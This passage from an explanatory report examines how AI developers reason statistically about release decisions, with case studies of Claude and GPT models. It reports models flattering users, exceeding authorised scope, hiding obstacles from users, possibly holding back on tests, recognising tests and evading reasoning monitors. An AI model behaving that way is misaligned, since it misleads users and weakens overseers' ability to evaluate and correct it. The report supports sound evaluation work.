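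The loss from a failure, L, is usually even less certain than the failure rate. If L is equally likely to be 50b or 500b, its expected value is 275b and the limit drops from 1% to 0.36%. With the uniform prior, 300 clean runs only just meet that limit. A decision-maker might learn more from spending an hour on how bad a failure would be than from another few hundred runs.

Kaur derives a related rule for choosing between two hypotheses, "unsafe" and "acceptable". The company should release the model when the odds that it is unsafe fall below 1/R, where R is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay unnecessarily. If R is 100 and the odds start out even, the evidence has to favour "acceptable" by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean runs when "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "acceptable" means 0.5%, and about 92,000 when the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%. Someone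 who starts with ten-to-one odds that the model is acceptable needs 458 runs in the first case, because the evidence only has to favour "acceptable" by a factor of 10.

### Should the upper end of the interval decide?

Decision-makers are commonly advised to release a model only if the upper end of the interval is below the limit. A policy that requires staff to rule out a level of risk already includes this rule. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) applies it to an evaluation system that might raise false alarms. The system raised none on 20 components, which puts the upper bound on its false-alarm rate at 13.9%. It passed because this was below the 20% tolerance set in advance. The paper notes that the result bounds the false-alarm rate under one sampling scheme and doesn't show that there are no false alarms.

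The advice can conflict with the cost rule. With a uniform prior, 150 clean runs give an expected failure rate of 0.66% and an upper limit of 2%. If the limit for release is 1%, the system passes the cost rule but fails the upper-end rule. Withholding it would give up an expected gain of about a third of b on every use. After 300 runs, the system would pass the cost rule even with two failures, since the expected rate would be 3/302, or 0.99%, but it would need zero failures to pass the upper-end rule.

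If a test of n runs has no failures, the upper limit is about 3/n and the expected rate under a uniform prior is about 1/n. Requiring the upper limit to meet the threshold therefore has roughly the same effect as tripling L. If the decision-maker has already chosen L to reflect how bad a failure would be, this requirement adds caution that nobody has argued for. The multiplier also varies between tests. For the file-deleting agent, the upper limit is about 1.7 times the expected rate with 8 failures in 100 runs, but less than 1.1 times with 800 in 10,000.

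There are still good reasons to give the upper end more weight. One is that harm may grow faster than the number of failures. For example, the people who repair the damage might manage a few break-ins but be overwhelmed by many at once. If harm grows with the square of the failure rate, a rate that is equally likely to be 0% or 2% does twice as much expected harm as a rate known to be 1%. But uncertainty can also lower expected harm. If the first failure does all the damage, expected harm depends on the chance of at least one failure. Over 100 uses, that chance is 63% for a rate known to be 1% and 43% for a rate that is equally likely to be 0% or 2%.

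When one failure could be a catastrophe, the cost rule can in principle account for it with an enormous L. If L is a million times b, the limit is about one in a million, and 300 clean runs are far too few under either rule. In practice people often can't put a figure on such a loss, and the upper end then serves as a rough substitute. The formula also leaves out irreversibility. A company that waits can still publish a model's weights later, but it can't take them back once they are published.

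Distrust of the test is a weaker reason to use the interval's upper end than it seems, because the upper end allows only for sampling noise. In the OpenAI study, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one. A threefold margin would not have covered that error. It would be better to widen the range based on how wrong such tests have been in the past. Williams and colleagues report that most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

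The strongest reason is often that the staff can test more. With a uniform prior and 150 runs without a failure, there is about a 12% chance that another 150 runs will produce three or more failures, which would change the decision from release to withhold. The extra runs are clearly worth doing if they take an afternoon, but they may not be if each one requires a week of an expert's time.

If staff recalculate an ordinary 95% limit after every batch of tests and stop the first time it is low enough, they will stop too early in more than 5% of cases. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a limit that stays valid however often staff check it. The limit applies to the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen before. They focus on new kinds because developers can fix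 or plan for the known ones. They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. It needed 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%. A variant that relied mostly on an AI grader cut the number of carefully checked sessions to 896 but needed 8,943 sessions in all. They also prove that no valid method can guarantee a quick answer, because testing may go on almost indefinitely if the true chance is only just below the tolerance.

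### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Directly testing for one-in-a-million failures is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller tests. The method of Jones and colleagues uses the fact that a prompt the model refuses may still have a small chance of causing a failure, and that this chance is higher for some prompts than for others. Staff estimate this chance, called the elicitation probability, for every prompt in a small test, either by sampling many answers or by reading the model's token probabilities. They then look at how quickly the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

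Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1% (10⁻²). The exponent halves when the prompts are ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻¹, or 10%, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least about 32%. The actual method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect a straight line under fairly general conditions.

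Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method was too low 72% of the time. However, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests, and the researchers assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

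Such a forecast can fail for the consistent model. If that model always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never comes close to failing on the others, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none of the failing prompts, so there will be no trend to extend. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows mathematically that the method tends to overestimate risk in typical cases, which is the safer direction, but can underestimate it when the test misses a rare group of prompts on which the model fails often.

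Later work deliberately makes the failure more common, then corrects the estimates for this. Angell and colleagues add a signal to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They sample from this altered model and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Reichherzer and colleagues instead reverse the change that safety training made to a model, measure the failure rate where it is high, and extend the trend back to the trained model. In 37 of 41 cases, their estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 graded runs, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

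Developers have the model access that these methods need, so the methods could plausibly become part of release testing. But the published trials mostly use small models and short answers, while an agent's work may run to hundreds of steps. The methods also estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already defined, on prompts that someone has already chosen. Simulating real use reduces the dependence on chosen prompts, but rare failures again require a very large sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%).

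### Can a test show what a model is unable to do?

Every limit so far applies to the model as the staff tested it. For dangerous abilities, a decision-maker usually wants to know what the model could do in the hands of someone more skilled or more patient. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat test results as a lower bound on ability, as OpenAI does. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them given several attempts.

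Kaur makes the same point about the choice of prompts. If a model fails only on a kind of prompt that is rare in the test and common in real use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use. Anyone who infers a limit from the test has to assume that its prompts are similar enough to those in real use, and defend that assumption separately.

Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that failing to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That seems too sweeping, because Kaur shows that a failed attempt can be quite strong evidence if the testers would very probably have succeeded against a model with the ability. Suppose a team of experts can draw out a dangerous ability in 90% of attempts on models known to have it, and wrongly reports success in 10% of attempts on models that lack it. One failed attempt by this team is then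 nine times as likely if the ability is missing, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a one-in-a-thousand failure. To measure the 90% rate, the team has to practise on a model that has the ability. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their testers do against them.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess the risk of misuse, if the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. A developer has some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but it loses them if the weights leak or it publishes them. The argument for relying on tests is weaker still for a model that might act harmfully by itself, because the model may be able to use abilities that no human tester has drawn out.

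More test runs can't rule out the possibility that a model recognises the test and behaves differently during it. Suppose the staff think there is a 5% chance that the model behaves well only under test and would fail in 20% of real uses. Such a model would produce clean runs, so clean runs can't reduce the 5%. This possibility alone adds one percentage point (5% of 20%) to the expected failure rate, whether the staff make 300 runs or 3 million. If the limit is 1%, no number of clean runs would justify release.

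The opportunity to behave differently does exist. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real users. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated conversations looked much more like real ones. The model can therefore tell conventional tests from real conversations when asked, but this doesn't show that it changes its behaviour. To bring the 5% down, staff need evidence from tests that the model can't easily recognise or from comparisons with its behaviour after earlier releases.

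## How have companies read mixed results in actual release decisions?

Applying the cost rule requires a failure rate, a loss and a benefit, but the public record of real release decisions never contains all three. In four decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI have described in some detail, the companies relied on comparisons, staff opinions and judgements about whether a result was too close to a threshold. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Some of it dates from after the outcome was known, so it may make the reasoning look tidier than it was.

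### Claude Opus 4: doubt treated as a positive finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under one of the policy's thresholds, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or similar weapons needed AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include stronger security against theft of the model and filters aimed at weapons-related requests.

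Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 included an uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance at a task. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only ordinary internet sources and others also with a version of Opus 4 without its safeguards. The people using the model scored markedly better. The improvement was below the multiple Anthropic had named as a sign of significant added risk, but the intervals around the group averages were wide. The company judged the result too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

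Uplift trials tend to give wide intervals because uplift is a ratio of two uncertain averages. Suppose, in an invented example, that the internet-only group scores 30% and the assisted group 60%, each give or take 10 points. The uplift is 2, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.9. A threshold of 2.5 would be above the measured uplift but within the interval. With four times as many participants and the same averages, the interval would shrink to about 1.7 to 2.4, entirely below the threshold. Running the model more often can't replace those participants, because most of the variation comes from differences between people.

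Anthropic released Opus 4 with the Level 3 protections and said it had not determined whether the model needed them. It treated this uncertainty the same way as a finding that the model did need them. This was consistent with its policy, which put the burden on the company to show that a model was below the threshold.

The cost rule can justify the same choice. If the safeguards cost c and would prevent a loss D if the model is dangerous, they are worth applying whenever the probability of danger exceeds c/D. If D is 100 times c, that probability has to exceed 1%, or 2% if the safeguards would prevent only half of the loss. Either way, the company does not have to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists, but with the safeguards in place Anthropic could release the model without waiting for a larger trial.

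Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time, gave participants less help. Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold and didn't apply the stronger protections. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that analyses AI companies' safety claims, objected that Anthropic repeatedly described Sonnet 4 as weaker than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacked the dangerous ability. The objection is fair, because if Opus 4 might be above the threshold, a weaker model might be above it too.

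### GPT-4o: good averages and uneasy testers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch it.

Before the launch, staff had four kinds of evidence. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness "generally looked good". Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. An A/B test compared the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked with the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

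The expert testers did not specifically report sycophancy, though some were concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it. Its tests of related problems such as deception were mostly used to track progress and did not directly block launches. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

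By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A hosted model is easier to withdraw than most products, but an audience that size can have a great many conversations in three or four days.

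OpenAI's account doesn't include test scores, the size of the A/B test or the number of uneasy testers, so outsiders cannot check how strong each signal was. It does show why user reactions were poor evidence about sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not it is good for users. A larger A/B test would have measured approval more precisely without revealing more about sycophancy.

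An invented example shows how much weight each signal deserved. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural flaw, and a good A/B result is 90% likely with or without the flaw. The good result then leaves the chance of a flaw at 10%. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 60% of flawed updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease is three times as likely if the update is flawed, so it raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 25%. That may well justify another week of testing, but it would hardly justify cancelling the update.

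The real values of those two percentages are unknown. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before it published its account, but it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that caused no trouble. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called OpenAI's decision to trust automated tests and A/B tests over its testers the "biggest miss". That seems right for this update, but always siding with uneasy testers might also have held back good updates.

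OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Staff tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could measure them only roughly and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to hands-on testing.

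### Claude Opus 4.6: a survey in place of a measurement

By February 2026, Anthropic's task tests were of little use for deciding whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research. The model had saturated most of them, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to show a limit to its ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wrote the most detailed outside account, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could serve as a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

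| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, less than a 50% chance | 11 | 15 |
| Some other answer | 5 | 0 |
| No direct answer to the question as intended | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five participants who had not chosen the lowest answer. It reported that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but left it out of the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

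The answer options were a bigger problem than the miscount. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 respondents had thought it was 30%, the result would have been unanimous, even though a 30% chance is far too high to rule something out. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

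Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers can also bias the count. If six people misread the question, and three answer too high and three too low, checking only the high answers corrects just the first three mistakes. METR rated this a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

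The survey's wording may have had a similar effect. Its title referred to the safety level that the answers would help rule in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought such phrases might nudge staff towards answers that understated the model's capabilities.

Sixteen people is a small sample. If the staff were a random sample of similar colleagues, the initial 5 out of 16 would give an interval of about 14% to 56% for the share who would not choose the lowest answer. A survey of 1,600 people would estimate opinion at Anthropic more precisely, but all of them could be wrong about the model in the same direction.

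METR had particular reason to doubt such staff opinions. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those programmers overestimated how much the AI helped, whereas METR worried that the surveyed staff might underestimate what the model could do, but opinions that far from the measurements are weak evidence in either direction. METR was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could judge what it might do with better tools.

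Two other objections concern the argument built on the survey. First, Anthropic looked at whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up progress while people still chose the research direction. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

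METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied substantially on evidence outside Anthropic's original report, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. The months of public use came after the release, so they could not have informed the release decision, which may have been right even though the published evidence for it was inadequate.

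Anthropic could veto publication of the review, which somewhat limited its independence, though METR reports that nothing was redacted. METR also saw private material, including a description of the model's typical mistakes, which it considered meaningful further evidence of low risk. Anthropic's decision-makers probably had more evidence than the survey, but the public can't assess that material.

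Anthropic responded to an unclear weapons result for Opus 4 in 2025 by strengthening its protections. In 2026, almost a third of the respondents initially declined to call research automation unlikely, and the company resolved the doubt by talking to them instead. That was sensible if they had misunderstood the question, but asking all 16 respondents again, with a clearer question and finer answer options, would have been more convincing and taken little extra time.

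### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: better or worse than the last model?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report, quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain as saying the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" in two other areas. These were staying within the scope of what the user had authorised and telling users about the work it had done.

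Laziness here means stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain told reporters there is a trade-off between the two qualities, as CBS News also reported. An agent that works around every obstacle will finish more tasks but also cross more boundaries. An average score across tests of task completion and respect for boundaries could therefore stay the same while the model became more dangerous.

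OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In an interview reported by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain described the two problems as regressions from that model. OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business. OpenAI could also wait fairly easily, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale.

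OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, again with mixed results. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has a section on "blocker deception", which is about whether a model admits that an obstacle stopped its work. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

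| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Better than GPT-6 Astra | Less likely to give up on a task | Higher scores on professional and scientific work |
| Similar | Not public | Most alignment tests |
| Worse than GPT-6 Astra | Honesty about its actions, staying within scope | Reporting obstacles, resistance to jailbreaks, visibility to monitors in some tests |
| Decision | Withheld | Released with added safeguards |

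OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. It then adjusted which high-risk requests the model would refuse, which Mowshowitz says partly fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce how often the model fails to mention obstacles. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and tightened access to the more permissive versions of the model.

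Both models had become worse at telling users what had happened during their work. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra, and there may be good reasons for treating them differently. GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions might have been rarer, less harmful, or easier to correct with instructions. It may also have stayed within scope, which GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably do. To check these explanations, a reader would need both models' failure rates on the same tests, with uncertainty intervals, and the level that OpenAI considered acceptable. OpenAI has not published a system card for GPT-6.1 Astra or given a number for the "bar" in its public statements.

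Researchers who commented at the time noticed the same gaps. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but called for a way to determine how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI also did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. OpenAI's November post on managing risk cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards, but adds no figures.

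Outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra also disagreed. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. Differences between the tests could also explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI had already rated the model "High" for biology, so the disagreement matters mainly for judging how close the model is to "Critical", the next level up. OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for that level.

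Comparing a new model with the previous one is useful because paired tests make the comparison more precise and the older model has a record in real use. But the baseline changes with each release, so small declines can add up unnoticed. Suppose four successive versions of the file-deleting agent fail in 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of runs, with 500 independent runs each. No version differs significantly from the one before it at the usual 5% level, so staff might call each one "similar". Yet the last fails two and a half times as often as the first, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. A fixed limit, or a comparison with the oldest acceptable version, would have revealed the drift.

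The earlier model may also be a flawed baseline. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported that a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. If GPT-6.2 Astra is in turn better at evading monitors in some tests, staff have twice compared a new model with one that was easier to monitor. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean safety has worsened, because tests become more misleading and the stakes rise as models improve. That seems right, but nobody has measured how large any such decline is.

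### Do published results support the safety conclusions?

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman complained more broadly that companies seldom explained why their results were evidence of safety. This criticism was strongest when the scores were high. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. It described one as nearly saturated, and on the other three the model matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, and it didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion.

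Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not consistently or completely get a user past the main obstacles to making a weapon. The company gave results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to count as dangerous, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. Stein-Perlman could not find what score would have counted as dangerous.

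Standards could also change between reports. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one biology test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that its next models were below the test's threshold, but did not repeat the warning.

The conclusion can depend heavily on how much effort the testers make. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the older version on the same tasks, so the gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its own test of AI research, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score allowing several attempts. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

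No company appears to have answered this criticism point by point. Anthropic cautioned that its scores on the research tasks were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman wanted to know why. Companies have good reason to keep the details of weapons tests private, but they could still state which score would count as dangerous without revealing the questions.

Later documents address part of the complaint. Anthropic now has to argue for the conclusions in its Risk Reports, and it let METR publicly dispute one of those arguments. When it reported the staff survey, Anthropic had also warned that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains what it thinks its alignment tests show about behaviour outside the tests, including how that evidence is limited when a model recognises a test.

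Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would much affect companies' safeguards or release decisions, which now looks too pessimistic. Anthropic had already added protections to Opus 4 after an inconclusive result, and in 2026 OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its internal tests. The complaint about explanations holds up better. Outsiders can see that the tests affected both decisions, but they can't tell from the published results what the companies would have done if the scores had been somewhat better or worse.

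In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic essentially concedes an objection at several points but leaves its conclusion unchanged. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of Anthropic's report.

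## How do people misread averages and intervals, and do experts do better?

Public records show what Anthropic and OpenAI concluded from mixed results, but little about how the people involved read the figures. Researchers study how people read such figures by showing them versions of the same result that differ in one detail, such as the width of an interval, and comparing their answers. Participants have included statisticians, medical professionals, government officials and online workers. The more closely an experiment resembles the work of AI evaluation staff, the more its findings apply to them.

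### Two sides of a line

Dichotomization means treating graded evidence as if it fell into two classes, such as pass and fail. Scientists usually draw the line at a p-value of 0.05 and call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is lower. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

In *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, McShane and Gal (2017) tested whether statisticians avoid this error. One of their questions describes a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, with a p-value of 0.025. Participants had to imagine being a patient, with no earlier studies to go on, and pick the drug that would give them the best chance of recovery.

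Drug A is the better choice whatever the p-value, because the best estimate of its recovery rate is higher. The p-value affects only how sure the patient can be. For someone who starts with no opinion about the drugs, A is about 98% likely to be better if the p-value is 0.04, and about 97% likely if it is 0.06. Yet the statisticians tended to interpret the evidence according to whether the p-value was above or below 0.05.

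The same two researchers had found this habit in other fields in 2016. In those surveys, the effect persisted but was weaker when people had to choose a treatment instead of judging which one worked better. In a release decision, evaluation staff mostly judge and describe the results, while decision-makers choose whether to release. If the same pattern holds there, the error is more likely to enter through the staff's summary than at the final vote.

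The journal published four commentaries and a rejoinder alongside the 2017 paper. They are listed in a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, also titled *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, where readers argued over whether the statisticians had made a mistake. One objected that nobody can choose a drug rationally without knowing its price and side effects, but later conceded that the question was only about the chance of recovery. Another defended the statisticians' caution, arguing that a large p-value means the data fit well with "no effect", so a careful person shouldn't treat them as evidence of an effect. The reply was that such data also fit with a small effect, or with a large one that a small or noisy study measured badly. Caution would be right if the statisticians had been asked whether the trial proved that A is better, but they were asked for a best bet.

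Students often read a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. In *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?*, Fidler (2006) gave ecology students a study with a fairly large effect but too small a sample to detect it reliably. When the results were presented as a significance test, 24 of 55 students (44%) misread them this way, compared with 10 of 55 (18%) when they were presented as confidence intervals. Tests of dangerous AI abilities are often small too, so "no significant increase in risk" can easily come from a test that was too small to detect an increase.

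In an invented example, a company wants to rule out a failure rate of 10% before releasing a model. With 11 failures in 200 runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is 9.6%, and with 12 failures it is 10.2%. One extra failure changes the finding from "ruled out" to "not ruled out", though it should barely change what anyone believes about the model.

A yes-or-no decision needs a cut-off, so a company that has promised to rule out 10% has to treat these two results differently. The mistake is to let the cut-off change how the evidence is described, for example by calling the first model safe and the second dangerous. Company policies built around thresholds encourage this mistake, which is a reason to expect it among evaluation staff. But the statisticians were answering a short questionnaire about a convention they had used for years, whereas staff who have worked on a test for weeks know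 how close the result was. The risk is probably greater for someone who sees only the word "below".

### Overlapping error bars

People often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to adjust a figure on a website until two averages with error bars looked only just significantly different. The answers of 473 respondents suggested that many severely misunderstood how error bars relate to statistical significance, did not properly distinguish confidence intervals from bars showing one standard error, and overlooked whether the two averages came from the same subjects or from different ones.

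Simple arithmetic shows why people misjudge significance when they go by whether error bars overlap. If two independent averages each have a standard error of s, their difference has a standard error of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. The difference is significant once it reaches 1.96 × 1.41s, or about 2.77s, but two 95% confidence intervals overlap until the averages are 3.92s apart. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives the practical rule that 95% intervals that just touch mean a p-value of about 0.01, and that they can overlap by about half an arm (the distance from the average to the end of the bar) before the p-value reaches 0.05. Bars of one standard error touch when the averages are only 2s apart, which isn't a significant difference (p is about 0.16).

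The reader therefore has to know which kind of bar the chart uses. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles that *Nature Methods* published in 2012. The error bars showed standard errors in 49% of cases and standard deviations in 42%, and they were not explained in 5%.

Here is an invented comparison between a new model and its predecessor, with 400 independent runs of each.

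| | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 7% | 4.5% to 9.5% |
| New model | 12% | 8.8% to 15.2% |

The intervals overlap, so a reader who relies on overlap would report no clear change. But the difference of 5 points has a standard error of about 2.1 points and a p-value of about 0.02. If both models attempted the same tasks and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points. The evidence that the new model is worse would then be very strong, even though the intervals would still overlap. This misreading makes approval more likely because reviewers miss declines.

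The experiment is fairly close to the work of evaluation staff, since its participants were published researchers comparing two averages. But the participants judged by eye, while staff with access to the data can calculate the difference directly. Executives looking at a slide, or outsiders reading a system card, usually can't. The participants also chose to answer an invitation, and training may have changed since 2005, so the experiment can't show how common the misreading is today.

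### A precise average and an unpredictable result

People can also read an interval around an average as if it described individual results, which confuses inferential uncertainty with outcome variability. To measure the effect, Hofman and colleagues asked online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice. The winner would receive 250 "Ice Dollars", and participants could rent a special boulder. The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the special one 104, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for both. Single slides vary so much that the special boulder beats the standard one only 57% of the time.

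Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. These intervals were about 2 metres wide, so the boulders looked clearly different. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides. The standard boulder's interval ran from about 70 to 130 metres and overlapped almost completely with the other boulder's. The table shows the average answers when the caption matched the chart.

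| | Saw confidence intervals | Saw prediction intervals | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Highest price they would pay for it, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

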